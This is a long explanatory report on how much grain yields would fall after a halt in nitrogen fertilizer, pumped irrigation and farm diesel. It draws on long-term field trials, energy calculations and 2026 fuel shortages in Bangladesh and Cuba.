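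At Broadbalk, researchers withheld nitrogen for one season from plots that had long received it. Wheat on these plots took up as much as 29 kg more nitrogen per hectare than wheat on plots that had never received any. This was about 15% of the annual dose of 192 kg, somewhat less than the average legacy in the nine experiments, although weeds made the result hard to interpret.

Legacy nitrogen also seems to have built up at Ropsley, another English wheat experiment. The share of fertilizer that the crop recovered rose between 1978 and 1990, apparently faster on plots that received more fertilizer. Better varieties or farming methods could explain some of this rise. In 1992 and 1993, researchers at Ropsley estimated the legacy using both labeled fertilizer and unfertilized subplots. The two methods gave broadly similar estimates across Ropsley and two sites in Iowa. With one outlier removed,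 the labeled-fertilizer estimates were about 7 percentage points higher, perhaps because labeled nitrogen exchanges with ordinary nitrogen in the soil, which makes the crop's use of new fertilizer appear smaller than it is.

The total nitrogen in a soil is a poor guide to how long the soil can supply a crop. In three of the experiments, the topsoil of fertilized plots contained only 10% more nitrogen than that of unfertilized plots, but crops took up 86% more nitrogen from it. The useful reserve is apparently a small, quickly decaying part of the organic matter. Crops could use it up with little change in the soil's measured total nitrogen.

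Not every field has such a reserve. *Residual N effect of long-term applications of cattle slurry* compared winter wheat grown on land with different fertilizer histories. It found that nitrogen left over from earlier mineral fertilizer had negligible value, and that wheat took up about as much nitrogen on land that had never received mineral fertilizer as on land that had.

### What happened when researchers stopped fertilizing

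The smallest first-year fall was in a heavily fertilized field near Beijing, where scientists had grown winter wheat and summer maize on the same plots every year since 2006. Some plots received 560 kg of synthetic nitrogen a year across the two crops, a conventional rate for the region, and others received about 350 kg from manure and fertilizer together. In October 2020, Tian, Cao and colleagues stopped all nitrogen on part of each plot and continued it on the rest. The first wheat crop without nitrogen produced 13% less grain, and the maize after it produced 26% less (*Resistance and Recovery of Crop Productivity From Contrasted Soil Fertility*, 2026).

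They express the result as a "resistance index", which averaged 0.90 for the first year. It is easy to read this as 90% of the normal yield, but the index is logarithmic:

Index = log₁₀(10 × yield without nitrogen ÷ yield with nitrogen)

An index of 1 means no yield loss, and an index of 0 means a 90% loss. Tian and colleagues call any index above 0.90 "strong", even though 0.90 corresponds to 10⁻⁰·¹, or about 79%, of normal yield. They also collected 161 index values from other published trials, with a median of 0.94, or 87% of normal yield.

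The later seasons at Beijing were worse for wheat. Converted from the index, the yields on the plots that held up best, which had received manure and straw for years, were:

| Year without nitrogen | Wheat, share of normal yield | Maize, share of normal yield |
|---|---|---|
| Second (2022) | 63% | 79% |
| Third (2023) | 43% | 89% |

All the other plots did worse. Nitrate in the top meter of soil fell by 81% on average, so the crops had relied largely on stored nitrate, which they could use only once. Tian and colleagues attribute maize's advantage to more efficient use of nitrogen. Maize also grows in summer, when warm soil releases nitrogen faster.

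In Iowa the soil's store of nitrogen from past fertilizer lasted for only one crop. Sawyer and Lundvall, in *Seasonal and Rotational Influences on Corn Nitrogen Fertilization*, used six sites where plots had received different nitrogen rates for more than a decade, from zero to about 270 kg per hectare. In 2017 and 2018 they planted maize on all the plots and applied no nitrogen. On land that had grown maize every year, the 2017 crop yielded about 3.5 tonnes per hectare where past rates had been zero and 6.9 tonnes where they had been high. By 2018 the advantage of the heavily fertilized plots had shrunk from 3.4 tonnes to about 0.6. Plots with past rates below roughly 75 to 100 kg showed no benefit even in the first year.

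Two Hungarian fields lost the benefit more slowly. Researchers had applied up to 348 kg per hectare for 29 years before they stopped in 1994, according to Bircsak, Csatho and colleagues (2005), in *Residual effects of previous nitrogen application in two Hungarian long-term field trials*. They then measured how much more grain the formerly fertilized plots produced than those that had never received nitrogen:

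| Harvest after stopping | Sandy loam, extra grain (t/ha) | Clay loam, extra grain (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| First (wheat) | 0.2–1.3 | 0.2–2.8 |
| Second (maize) | 0.4–1.3 | 1.1–2.8 |
| Third (maize) | 0.8–2.0 | 0.0–1.1 |

The ranges cover plots with different past nitrogen rates. On the clay loam, old nitrate had collected about 1.5 meters down, and the benefit from past fertilizer was large for two harvests before it dropped. The sandy loam had no such store of nitrate, yet the benefit did not shrink in three years. Soil texture alone is therefore not enough to predict how long the benefit will last. At both sites, however, the yield advantage of freshly fertilized crops grew each year.

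The longest record with two crops a year comes from Tokyo. Zhou, Ata-Ul-Karim and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Association Between Inherent Soil Nutrient Availability and Crop Responses*, followed a field of volcanic soil where wheat and maize had received standard fertilizer since 1993. In 2007 the researchers stopped applying nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium to half of it. Within four years, the total above-ground weight of the unfertilized wheat fell to about 30% of the fertilized crop's, and from 2013 to 2018 it stayed between 10 and 25%. Maize settled at roughly 31 to 46%. The soil's available nitrogen had halved by 2010 and fallen by nearly four-fifths by 2017.

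Yields also became uneven. After three years without fertilizer, grain yield in the Tokyo field varied by 42 to 52% from spot to spot, although available nitrogen varied by only 9%. Neighboring farms on similar soil might therefore have quite different harvests if fertilizer stopped.

The seed and chemical company Bayer has grown irrigated maize without fertilizer on a single strip in Nebraska since 2010. *Long-Term Impact of Fertilizer Withdrawal on Corn Yield Potential and Soil Properties* (2024) reports that the first crop, which followed soybeans, yielded 11.6 tonnes per hectare and the second yielded 7.1. Yields then declined more slowly until 2014 and leveled off at around 4.4 tonnes, with 3.9 in 2023. The strip had no replicates, and the irrigation water added about 12 kg of nitrogen a year, but better-designed trials show a similar pattern of a decent first crop, a steep fall and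 then a low plateau.

Yields on poor soils can also stay steady for a season without nitrogen. *Balanced NPK fertilization enhances maize yield and shapes rhizosphere bacterial communities* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports no statistically significant loss in the first year that maize in Sichuan went without nitrogen. With only three plots per treatment, the trial could have missed a moderate loss. The loss was clear from the second year, and over ten years the crop averaged 4.1 tonnes without nitrogen and 7.2 with full fertilizer.

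There is less evidence from Africa. In an experiment in Zimbabwe that began on unusually fertile land, maize yields fell from 5–8 tonnes in the first year to 0.1–6 tonnes in the ninth, with most of the decline in the first five years. *Why organic resources and current fertilizer formulations in Southern Africa cannot sustain maize productivity* reports that yields fell even with mineral nitrogen, but fell more without it. Other nutrients and two dry years probably also contributed to the decline.

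Old fields that have never received fertilizer differ because they have no nitrogen left over from past applications to lose. Top Crop Manager, a Canadian farm magazine, describes wheat experiments dating from 1911 in which unfertilized yields generally rose for the first eight decades, probably because of better varieties and weed control. Wheat grown after a year of bare fallow yielded almost twice as much as wheat grown after wheat, because water and nitrate built up in the soil during the fallow year. But the field produced nothing that year, so the total harvest hardly changed.

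The loss is reversible, at least where the soil is otherwise healthy. At Beijing, Tian and colleagues also gave manure and mineral nitrogen to plots that had received none for 14 years. The first wheat crop produced 178% more grain than plots left unfertilized, and the maize produced 94% more. Judging by the recovery index, which uses the same logarithmic scale, the wheat reached about 78% of the normal high yield at once. If factories restarted after several years, harvests could therefore recover within a season or two after fertilizer reached farms.

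### Why soybean and flooded rice lose less

Soybean is a legume and fixes most of its own nitrogen, so it loses much less yield without fertilizer than maize or barley does. *Bayesian Inference of Baseline Fertility and Treatment Effects* reports that after 20 years of farming on fertile topsoil, fertilizer raised maize yields by 62%, barley by 113% and soybean by only 7%. Yields without fertilizer were therefore about 38% lower for maize, 53% lower for barley and 7% lower for soybean. *Impact of the Nitrogen on Nutrient Dynamics in Soybean–Grass Intercropping* also cites a finding that the amount of fertilizer farmers gave to maize had no substantial effect on the soybean crop that followed.

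Soybean also helps the next grain crop, but only briefly. At the Iowa sites, maize planted right after soybean in 2017 yielded the same regardless of the past fertilizer rate. A year later, after one crop of maize, Sawyer and Lundvall found no remaining effect from the soybean. American farmers who alternate the two crops would therefore have some protection every other year, but their maize would still need nitrogen to yield well.

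Flooded rice loses less for other reasons. Free-living microbes fix more nitrogen in a paddy than in a wheat or maize field, so the unfertilized crop yields more to begin with. Fertilizer is also less effective in a paddy, because urea spread there loses much of its nitrogen to the air as ammonia, and bacteria in the waterlogged soil, where oxygen is scarce, turn nitrate back into nitrogen gas. Each kilogram of fertilizer therefore adds less to the yield, so less is lost when the fertilizer stops. Van Grinsven and colleagues found a much weaker response in four long-term trials in India and Nepal, where farmers grow rice in summer and wheat in winter, but they call the rice curve provisional. The winter wheat grown on the same land is not protected in these ways.

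### Why phosphorus and potassium run down more slowly

A halt in trade or industry would probably stop supplies of all three main fertilizers, but a lack of phosphorus or potassium takes longer to reduce yields than a lack of nitrogen. Nitrate dissolves in water and washes away easily, and bacteria can turn it into gas. Phosphorus binds tightly to iron, aluminum or calcium in the soil, and clay holds potassium. Much of the phosphorus and potassium that farmers applied in past years therefore stays in the field, although crops cannot take up all of it quickly.

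The Sichuan maize trial measured the difference by leaving out one nutrient at a time. Guo and colleagues estimated the average loss of yield per year, relative to fully fertilized maize:

| Nutrient left out | Average yearly loss | First year of lasting significant loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 4.68% | 2013 (second harvest) |
| Phosphorus | 1.39% | 2019 (eighth harvest) |
| Potassium | 1.08% | 2019 (eighth harvest) |

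Soil tests elsewhere show similar results. In the Tokyo field, available phosphorus fell by about a quarter in the ten years after fertilizing stopped, while available nitrogen fell by almost 80%. In Bayer's Nebraska strip, available phosphorus halved in 12 years.

A crop short of nitrogen grows less and so needs less of other nutrients. At Broadbalk, adding phosphorus made no significant difference to wheat on plots with little nitrogen. Phosphorus and potassium would become more important if nitrogen fertilizer became available again before they did, because a larger crop would deplete the soil's supply faster. Yields would suffer sooner on fields already short of them.

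### Plausible yields over ten harvests

A field's yield loss also depends on how much fertilizer it received before. Farmers apply about 50 kg of nitrogen per hectare to cereals in Kenya and 150 to 200 kg in the Netherlands, according to van Grinsven and colleagues. If both soils supply another 30 kg per hectare, the pooled curve implies that the Kenyan field would eventually lose nearly 60% of its yield and the Dutch field about three-quarters. Maximum yields are 3 to 6 tonnes per hectare in Kenya and 8 to 10 in the Netherlands, so the Kenyan field would lose roughly 1.5 tonnes per hectare and the Dutch field about 7. The Kenyan soil would also hold little nitrogen from past fertilizer, so most of the loss there would probably come in the first season.

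The table below is an illustration based on the trials, not a measurement or a forecast. It assumes one wheat or maize harvest a year, normal weather, and continued supplies of water, fuel, pesticides and other nutrients. The rich soil is deep, high in organic matter and heavily fertilized for decades. Its yields start near the Beijing average and settle slightly below the median of the long-term experiments, some of which had not yet reached their lowest yields. The poor soil is thin or sandy and holds little nitrogen in reserve, although it was well fertilized until the supply stopped. Its yields start a little below the English first-season result and end near Broadbalk's.

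| Illustrative yield | Rich soil (t/ha) | Share of normal | Poor soil (t/ha) | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | 8.0 | 100% | 4.0 | 100% |
| Harvest 1 | 6.4 | 80% | 2.0 | 50% |
| Harvest 2 | 4.8 | 60% | 1.4 | 35% |
| Harvest 3 | 4.0 | 50% | 1.2 | 30% |
| Harvest 10 | 3.2 | 40% | 0.8 | 20% |

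## What happens to irrigated crops when the pumps stop?

Nitrogen left in the soil can supply crops for a harvest or more, but stored water lasts only days or weeks. Without rain in midsummer, maize starts to run short of water about 10 days after a full irrigation on good loam, and after about 5 days on sand. Farmers who depend on wells would lose their supply as soon as the pumps stopped, while many of those on gravity-fed canals would still have water. Losing all irrigation would cut the world's cereal harvest by about 20%. Losing only the pumps would cut it by perhaps half as much, with the worst losses in dry regions and dry seasons.

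### How much food depends on pumped water

In 2022, farmers had irrigation equipment on 22.5% of the world's cropland, and this land produced 48% of all crops by value, according to *The State of the World’s Land and Water Resources* (2025) from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. The share of cropland had risen slightly to 23% by 2023, according to Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable*.

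The 48% overstates irrigation's share of food, because farmers with reliable water grow more fruit, vegetables and spices, which sell for more. FAO estimates that irrigated crops yield 76% more than rain-fed ones, that irrigated land carries 25% more crops a year, and that the produce is worth 45% more. Multiplying these gives the advantage of an irrigated hectare:

1.76 × 1.25 × 1.45 ≈ 3.2

Leaving aside the difference in price, an irrigated hectare produces 2.2 times as much as a rain-fed one. At that ratio, irrigated land would grow about 39% of the world's crops by weight, close to the commonly quoted 40% of food.

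Wells supply about 40% of irrigated farmland, but they accounted for 89% of the energy used for irrigation between 2000 and 2010, since most river water needs little lifting. Diesel provided about 74% of the energy for pumping groundwater and electricity the other 26%. Diesel pumps use more than twice as much energy per cubic meter as electric ones, so each type probably lifted about half of the groundwater. These are rough global estimates that assume farmers used diesel wherever the grid did not reach and leave out solar pumps, which were rare then.

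India used more energy for irrigation than any other country, about 28% of the world total. Its area watered from wells grew from 12 million hectares in 1970 to 40 million in 2010, according to *Energy conservation prospects in water intensive Paddy-Wheat cropping system for groundwater pumping*. *Groundwater depletion in India* reports that groundwater now supports more than 60% of the country's irrigation. The 2017–18 census counted 23.1 million small irrigation schemes, 94.8% of which used groundwater, according to a government answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, in 2024. Abhipedia, an exam-preparation site that summarizes the census, puts the share running on electricity at 76% and on diesel at 22%. The mix has since shifted further from diesel. In the eastern state of Bihar, for example, farmers have installed more than 200,000 electric pumps since 2015.

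Farmers in Pakistan irrigate with both wells and the Indus canals. Groundwater there is shrinking by an average of 6.3 mm of water a year, compared with 31 mm in northwestern India, according to *Economic and environmental impact assessment of sustainable future irrigation practices*. Leaking canals probably explain part of the difference, because the water they lose refills the groundwater. If the pumps stopped, Pakistani farmers would still have canal water, but they would have the least in winter, when the rivers are low and the wheat is growing.

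On the North China Plain, most rain falls in summer, when farmers grow maize, so the maize would often survive without pumping. Winter wheat depends heavily on wells, most of them electric, because it grows through the dry months and gets only about a third of its water from rain. Groundwater in the Hai basin, which covers the north of the plain, is shrinking by 17 mm a year.

Farmers on the US High Plains, from South Dakota to Texas, use electricity, natural gas and diesel to pump groundwater from the vast Ogallala aquifer, mostly for sprinklers that circle the field on wheels. *Towards practice-based greenhouse gas emissions accounting* attributes 69% of US emissions from farm pumps to electricity and 85% to groundwater pumping. If the pumps stopped, many High Plains farmers could go back to rain-fed wheat and sorghum, but they would harvest much less than they now get from irrigated maize.

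### Canals, pumping stations and wells

Where a canal begins at a reservoir or a weir across a river, gravity carries the water to the fields. The water would keep flowing without power for as long as the river or reservoir had water. People would still have to open and close gates, repair banks and clear silt. If they stopped, less water would arrive each year, especially at farms near the far end of the canal.

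Other canals start at a pumping station that lifts water from a river below. They would drain within hours or days of a power failure, a problem North Korea faced in the 1990s. Some systems need power only at the last step. In Egypt, gravity brings Nile water to most villages, but many canals lie about a meter below the fields, and farmers lift the water with small pumps.

When the power fails, a spare diesel engine cannot always keep a well running. *The changing impact of rural electrification on Indian agriculture* reports that Indian wells deeper than 70 meters need submersible pumps, which run only on electricity. Without grid power, their owners would need a generator and fuel for it.

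Sprinklers also need pressure, typically about 3 bar, which takes as much energy to produce as lifting the water another 30 meters. Without a pump, a farmer with sprinklers could be unable to irrigate even beside a full canal, although flooding the field through furrows might work if the land is level enough.

### How many days a crop can wait

Suppose that the pump on a Nebraska maize field fails in mid-July, just after a full irrigation. A loam holds about 150 mm of usable water per meter of depth, and the maize roots reach about one meter down. Plants take up the first half of this water easily. After that the soil holds the rest more tightly, and the leaves partly close their pores, which saves water but slows growth. In hot weather the crop uses about 7.5 mm a day, so the time before it runs short is:

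(150 × 0.5) ÷ 7.5 = 10 days

If the farmer last irrigated a week before the pumps stopped, only three days remain. A sandy soil that holds 70 mm per meter gives the crop less than five days even when full. Winter wheat on the same loam in a cool spring might use 3 mm a day and last 25 days. Rain extends these times, and 30 mm would give the maize another four days.

The maize does not die on day 11. Its water use falls roughly in proportion to the usable water left in the soil, to half of normal by day 17 and a third by day 21. How much yield this costs depends mainly on the stage of growth. Agronomists estimate the loss with a simple rule:

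share of yield lost = K × share of water need not met

For maize, K (the percentage of yield lost for each 1% shortfall in water) is about 0.4 in early growth, 1.5 at flowering, 0.5 while the grain fills and 0.2 as it ripens. If the crop gets 30% less water than it needs during flowering, it loses about 45% of its yield. The same shortage reduces yield by 12% in early growth and by 6% near ripening.

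If the ten days run out just as flowering begins and no rain falls, the crop gets only about 43% of the water it needs over the next 20 days, and the rule gives a yield loss of about 85%. The rule is unreliable for such a severe shortage, but the harvest would clearly be poor. A pump failure in September would do almost no damage.

Rice in a flooded paddy runs short of water sooner. Its roots are shallow, and the field loses water by seepage as well as through the plants. If the field loses 8 mm a day, a layer 5 cm deep is gone in about six days. The mud below stays wet a little longer. Drought at flowering makes many of the flowers sterile, leaving empty husks.

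### Why muscle cannot replace most pumps

A hectare of dry-season rice needs roughly 10,000 cubic meters of irrigation water, enough to cover it one meter deep. Lifting that much water, which weighs 10,000 tonnes, from a well 50 meters deep takes:

10,000,000 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 50 m ≈ 4.9 billion joules ≈ 1,360 kWh

A fit adult can sustain about 75 watts of useful work for eight hours, or 0.6 kWh a day. At that rate, the lift would take almost 2,300 days of labor. To finish within a 120-day season, 19 people would have to work every day on a single hectare, and friction and leaks in a simple pump could easily double that number.

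The energy needed falls in proportion to the depth:

| Lift | Energy before losses (kWh) | Days of labor | Workers per hectare for 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 27 | 45 | 0.4 |
| 5 m | 136 | 227 | 2 |
| 10 m | 273 | 454 | 4 |
| 50 m | 1,363 | 2,271 | 19 |
| 200 m | 5,450 | 9,083 | 76 |

People irrigated by hand or foot for thousands of years, but mainly from rivers, canals and shallow wells. This would still be practical where the water is within a few meters of the surface. In the 1980s and 1990s, Bangladeshi farmers bought hundreds of thousands of treadle pumps, which are worked by stepping on pedals. But a pump at ground level relies on air pressure to push water up the pipe, so in practice it can draw water from only about 7 or 8 meters down. Farmers with deeper wells would need buckets on ropes or a pump mechanism down in the well, and many modern boreholes are too narrow for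 an ordinary bucket.

The water table across most of Punjab and Haryana, two of India's main grain states, is 10 to 40 meters down, according to *Modelling water levels of northwestern India*. In Punjab it fell by about 8.9 meters between 2000 and 2019, according to *Emerging Issues and Potential Opportunities in the Rice–Wheat Cropping System*. Without pumps, that decline alone would add about 400 days of human labor to lifting every 10,000 cubic meters of water.

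Draft animals would help, but a pair of bullocks delivering 600 watts for six hours a day would need more than a year to lift the water for one hectare 50 meters. Human muscles turn about a quarter of the food energy they use into work, so people lifting the same water would need about 4.7 million kilocalories on top of their ordinary needs. A harvest of five tonnes of grain contains about 17 million kilocalories, so more than a quarter of it would go to feeding this labor, or more than half if the pump wasted half of the workers' effort.

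### What irrigated land yields on rain alone

Most irrigated land would still grow something without irrigation. According to FAO, irrigated crops yield 30 to 300% more than rain-fed ones, so relying on rain alone would cut yields by 23 to 75%. In deserts such as Egypt's, fields would yield nothing.

Without irrigation, cereal production on today's irrigated land would fall by nearly half, and total cereal production by about 20%. FAO's averages give a similar result for all crops. If irrigated land produced only as much as the average rain-fed hectare, its output would fall by 55%. Since irrigated land grows about 39% of the world's crops, total production would fall by 21%. The 21% estimate is probably somewhat too low, because farmers tend to irrigate where rain is scarce.

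Both estimates are for the loss of all irrigation, including gravity-fed canals. If the loss were proportional to area, a halt in well pumping alone would cut the world's cereal harvest by about 8% (40% of 20%). Losing the pumps that lift river and canal water would add to this, so 10% is a reasonable guess, although some farmers who lost their wells could use more canal water.

A world average is a poor guide to losses in a country where pumps make an extra growing season possible. Most of India's rain comes between June and September, but wheat grows from November to April. Without pumps, many farmers would lose nearly all of their wheat but still harvest a fair monsoon crop. They could switch to hardier winter crops such as chickpeas and barley in later years, but it would be too late to adapt in the first year if the pumps stopped after sowing. A dense stand of wheat or maize planted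 for irrigation may then do worse than a crop planted for rain, because it uses up the soil's water sooner.

Some Indian farmers have already permanently lost irrigation. In part of southern India, wells began to dry up in the mid-2000s, according to *Groundwater irrigation reduces overall poverty but increases socioeconomic vulnerability*. Farmers with enough capital drilled as deep as 300 meters. Others returned to rain-fed farming, often in debt, and some had to sell their livestock or hand over their land. They could still buy food grown elsewhere, though, which might not be possible if pumps stopped everywhere.

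### Bangladesh's diesel shortage in 2026

In spring 2026, war involving Iran cut fuel supplies to Bangladesh during the season for boro, the dry-season rice that makes up more than half of the country's rice harvest. Farmers transplant boro in December and January, irrigate it for months and harvest it in April and May. They rely on about 1.04 million shallow tube wells and 184,000 low-lift pumps, most of them diesel, according to The Daily Star's *Diesel crunch hits farm heartlands*.

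A hectare of boro needs 120 to 150 liters of diesel, according to The Daily Observer (2026). If about 15% of the fuel's energy goes into lifting water, that is enough to raise 10,000 cubic meters by 7 or 8 meters, a plausible depth for such wells. But a farmer near Dhaka told Reuters that some filling stations sold only 5 liters per person (*Diesel crunch hits Bangladesh farmers in key planting season*, Otago Daily Times). At that rate, a farmer would have to queue 24 to 30 times to irrigate one hectare for the season. He said he sometimes waited all day without getting any diesel, and his seedlings were turning yellow.

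Similar reports came from much of the country. Farmers in 16 northern districts told UNB they could not irrigate (*Diesel shortage in Bangladesh’s northern districts*). In a southern coastal district, paddies cracked and plants withered when the grain should have been filling, according to The Daily Observer's *Taltali Boro fields drying up for fuel crisis* (2026).

Electric pumps were not always reliable either. Cox's Bazar, in the southeast, has 7,146 irrigation pumps, about 70% of them diesel, according to Dhaka Tribune. In The Financial Express article *Fuel crunch disrupts Boro cultivation in Cox's Bazar*, the district's deputy director of agriculture said that more than half stood idle for lack of diesel and that frequent power cuts were making matters worse.

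Despite all this, *Grain and Feed Annual* (Ahmed, 2026), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, forecast only a small national loss, with a boro harvest of 20.2 million tonnes, 1.5% below the previous year's, from the same area. Ahmed attributed the loss to shortages of both fuel and fertilizer, so diesel may account for only part of it. But two weeks later, *Record Boro harvest likely amid falling paddy prices* (Wardad, 2026) reported that Bangladeshi officials expected the harvest to beat the previous record of 21.3 million tonnes, helped by a larger planted area.

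Both figures date from before the end of the harvest, and even the final total could not isolate the effect of diesel, because floods also destroyed rice between April 26 and May 4. The government estimated the flood losses at 214,000 tonnes and a Dhaka research institute at 339,000, according to Halder's *Haor Boro loss 1.25 lakh tonnes higher than govt estimate*. These losses are about as large as the whole decline in Ahmed's forecast. In July the government held a record 2.4 million tonnes of grain, according to BSS's *Bangladesh's food grain stock reaches record 2.39 million tonnes* (2026). Imports and state purchases also affect that stock, so it is weak evidence about the harvest, but it suggests that supply did not collapse.

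Bangladesh probably avoided heavier losses because diesel was scarce but still available. Farmers queued, bought a few liters at a time and pumped at night. Some had stored fuel, and a little rain fell in March. Rice can often survive a late irrigation if the next one arrives before the plants have been dry for long. Without any diesel or electricity, damage like that in Cox's Bazar and the coastal fields would probably have been much more common.

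### How far solar pumps would help

A standalone solar pump needs neither fuel nor a grid, and it works best on the hot, clear days when crops use the most water. In India, 5 kW of panels might generate 25 kWh on a sunny day. If half of that energy goes into lifting water, the pump can raise about 92 cubic meters from a depth of 50 meters, enough for 1.5 hectares of a crop that uses 6 mm of water a day. The same panels could water more than 7 hectares from a depth of 10 meters.

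Indian farmers had more than 1 million standalone solar pumps in 2026, according to Lokmat Times. If each watered 1.5 hectares, they would cover about 4% of the 40 million hectares that India irrigated from wells in 2010. The share could be several times higher with shallow wells, although many of those pumps are smaller. Owners could also supply their neighbors, but in Bihar three out of four pump owners say they sell no water.

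India has another 1.3 million grid-connected pumps with solar power. Many of these would probably stop in a blackout, because most grid-connected solar systems switch off automatically when the grid fails, to protect people repairing the lines. Owners with the right equipment can run them without the grid, and electricians could probably convert some of the others.

Poorer farmers have had the most trouble getting solar pumps. Gaon Connection, an Indian rural news outlet, found that small and marginal farmers in part of Uttar Pradesh could not afford the upfront cost, even under a government scheme. Solar pumps also depend on industry for repairs. Panels often last more than 20 years, but pumps and electronic controllers tend to fail much sooner, so a village without spare parts would have to strip some pumps to keep others running.

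## What happens to farm work when diesel runs out?

A farmer whose crop has enough rain or canal water still needs diesel to plant, harvest and haul it. An American maize farm burns about 52 liters per hectare in a season, slightly more than half of it on harvesting and hauling. The world's stored diesel could run farm machines for about a year, but only if farmers, who now use roughly 8% of all diesel, received three-quarters of the stock. Draft animals could eventually replace tractors, but breeding and training enough of them would take years in heavily mechanized regions.

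### Fuel use on a grain farm

Michigan State University Extension's *Taming farm fuel costs using farm level planning* (2026) lists the diesel that each job takes on an example farm. Converted to liters per hectare and rounded, the figures are:

| Work | Maize | Soybean |
|---|---|---|
| Plowing and cultivating | 14 | 6 |
| Planting | 5 | 3 |
| Fertilizing and spraying | 6 | 4 |
| Combining | 12 | 9 |
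| Hauling the grain about ten miles | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 52 | 38 |

Some crops can need much more diesel than others. *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production* (Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues, 2024) uses figures of 43 liters per hectare for wheat and 118 for potatoes, excluding haulage.

Farmers could save the most fuel by plowing less. *Fuel Requirements*, from the University of Nebraska's CropWatch, lists 49 liters per hectare for all the work before harvest on a fully plowed field, and 13 liters with no-till, in which farmers plant straight into the remains of the last crop. But no-till farmers usually kill weeds with herbicide instead of burying them, so saving this fuel would be harder if pesticides ran out too.

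Drying maize takes more energy than all the field work, though little of that energy comes from diesel. *Energy consumption for row crop production* (Hanna, Sawyer and Petersen, 2012) reports that a hot-air dryer uses about 150 liters of propane and 44 kWh of electricity to remove 5 percentage points of moisture from a hectare's crop of 11 tonnes. The propane alone contains nearly twice as much energy as the 52 liters of diesel used for field work. Without dryers, farmers could leave the maize standing until it dried, but they would lose some of it to wind and rot. They could also pick whole ears and store them in slatted cribs, as earlier generations did. They could not store damp maize from a combine this way, because a combine strips the kernels from the cob, and damp loose kernels soon go moldy in a bin. Soybeans usually dry well enough in the field. Rice mills can burn their own husks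 to dry rice, and Cuba set a target of drying 80% of its rice this way by mid-2026, according to CiberCuba's *Cuban agriculture goes back to oxen and windmills* (2026).

High prices alone are unlikely to stop a harvest. American diesel reached a record $6.05 a gallon on September 11, 2026, just as farmers were starting to harvest maize and soybeans (Ingram and Thanawala, 2026, *Diesel prices are hitting record highs at a bad time*). At that price, 52 liters costs about $84, or 5% of the value of 11 tonnes of maize at $4 a bushel. A farmer would pay several times as much rather than leave the crop in the field, but would lose the whole crop if there were no diesel to buy.

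### Lost yield, abandoned fields and spoiled grain

A fuel shortage lowers yield when farmers plant late or cannot control weeds. In the American Midwest, maize planted in early June instead of early May typically yields around a fifth less. The shortage also reduces the harvested area, because some fields never get planted. Some of the ripe crop may then stand too long or spoil before it reaches anyone. Wheat left standing drops its grain, and wet weather makes the kernels sprout in the ear.

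These losses multiply. If late planting cuts yield by 10%, farmers leave 30% of the land unplanted, and 20% of the ripe crop is lost, the remaining harvest is:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50

Without diesel, half of the food is lost, and a study of yield alone would miss most of that loss. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistical model to estimate that a lack of machinery lowers soybean yields by 36%, but the estimate does not count fields that nobody plants.

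Cuba seems to have suffered all of these losses in 2026, after the United States blocked its oil supplies. Coto (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, visited a farm where clearing the land took at least three days instead of 15 minutes. The farmer had watched crops go to waste, and delivery trucks did not always come. By the end of April, farmers had completed only 70% of the planting campaign, according to CiberCuba's *Farmer's Day finds Cuba with empty markets* (2026). In July, dozens of Cubans were advertising farms for sale because they had no fuel for irrigation, tractors or deliveries, according to 14ymedio's *Los guajiros cubanos intentan vender tierras a precio de remate* (2026).

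It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the lack of diesel, because Cuban farmers also lacked fertilizer, seed and electricity. The rice harvest had already fallen from 304,000 tonnes in 2018 to 111,000 in 2025, before the blockade.

### Would stored diesel last a year?

Moersdorf and colleagues assume that farm machinery could run normally for the first year after a worldwide loss of electricity. Farming used oil products equivalent to about 111 million tonnes of oil in 2018, and an earlier study put the diesel in above-ground storage at 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent. Dividing the two gives:

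147 ÷ 111 ≈ 1.3 years

The farm figure includes some gasoline and other fuels, so the diesel might last a little longer. But the calculation assumes that only farms use the diesel. The world burns roughly 1.4 billion tonnes of diesel a year, and at that rate the stock would last less than six weeks. If governments took ten days to begin rationing, farmers and other users would burn about 38 million tonnes, and the remaining 109 million would no longer cover a full year of farming.

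Moersdorf and colleagues set aside another 172 million tonnes of stored gasoline for essential transport. But most heavy trucks run on diesel, as do many trains and the backup generators at hospitals and waterworks. Cuba's generators ran short of diesel too, according to eNCA's *Starved of fuel, Cubans scramble to make ends meet*. A government that gave all its diesel to farmers would have trouble moving the harvest to cities.

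Much of the stock is also far from farms, at refineries, ports and large depots, and some of it fills pipelines or lies at the bottom of tanks. Filling stations need electricity to pump fuel from their underground tanks, but a hand pump could do this fairly easily. At 30 liters a minute, a farmer could pump a season's fuel for 100 hectares in about three hours. Getting the fuel to the station would be harder without working phones, payment systems or depot equipment. Moersdorf and colleagues assume distribution would still be possible, so their year of normal machine use is a best case.

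The stock may also be smaller now. Khan and Cavale (2026) reported in *Global diesel shortage likely to last into 2027* that the shortage caused by the wars in Iran and Ukraine was unlikely to ease before 2027.

Strict rationing could make the fuel last much longer. The world harvests about 730 million hectares of cereals. At 52 liters per hectare, farming all of that land would take about 32 million tonnes of diesel, or 22% of the stock. The stock is therefore probably enough to grow and harvest a year's cereals, if people can protect it and deliver it on time.

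New Zealand has a similar margin in theory. Its planned reserve of 284 million liters would last 28 days at normal use, or about nine months if everyone cut consumption by 90%. Feeding the whole population on wheat would take only about 5.4 million liters a year, including fuel for a short trip to the mill. Boyd and colleagues therefore estimate that the reserve could support essential food production for two years or more. They note that diesel normally keeps for only 6 to 24 months, so even a large reserve could not power tractors for a decade.

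### Replacing tractors with animals and people

Moersdorf and colleagues estimate how many cattle it would take to replace tractors on farms. They start from a historical figure of 7.4 hectares per draft animal and lower it to 5 because modern cattle have not been bred for work. The lower figure is close to the American ratio around 1915, when farms kept about 26 million horses and mules for some 135 million harvested hectares, or 5.2 hectares per animal.

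The world's cereal land would therefore need about 100 to 150 million working animals. That is far fewer than the 1.44 billion cattle alive in 2014, but many cattle are calves or dairy cows, few have ever worn a yoke, and they are often far from the large grain farms. Moersdorf and colleagues calculate how many animals each area would need and assume they are available there.

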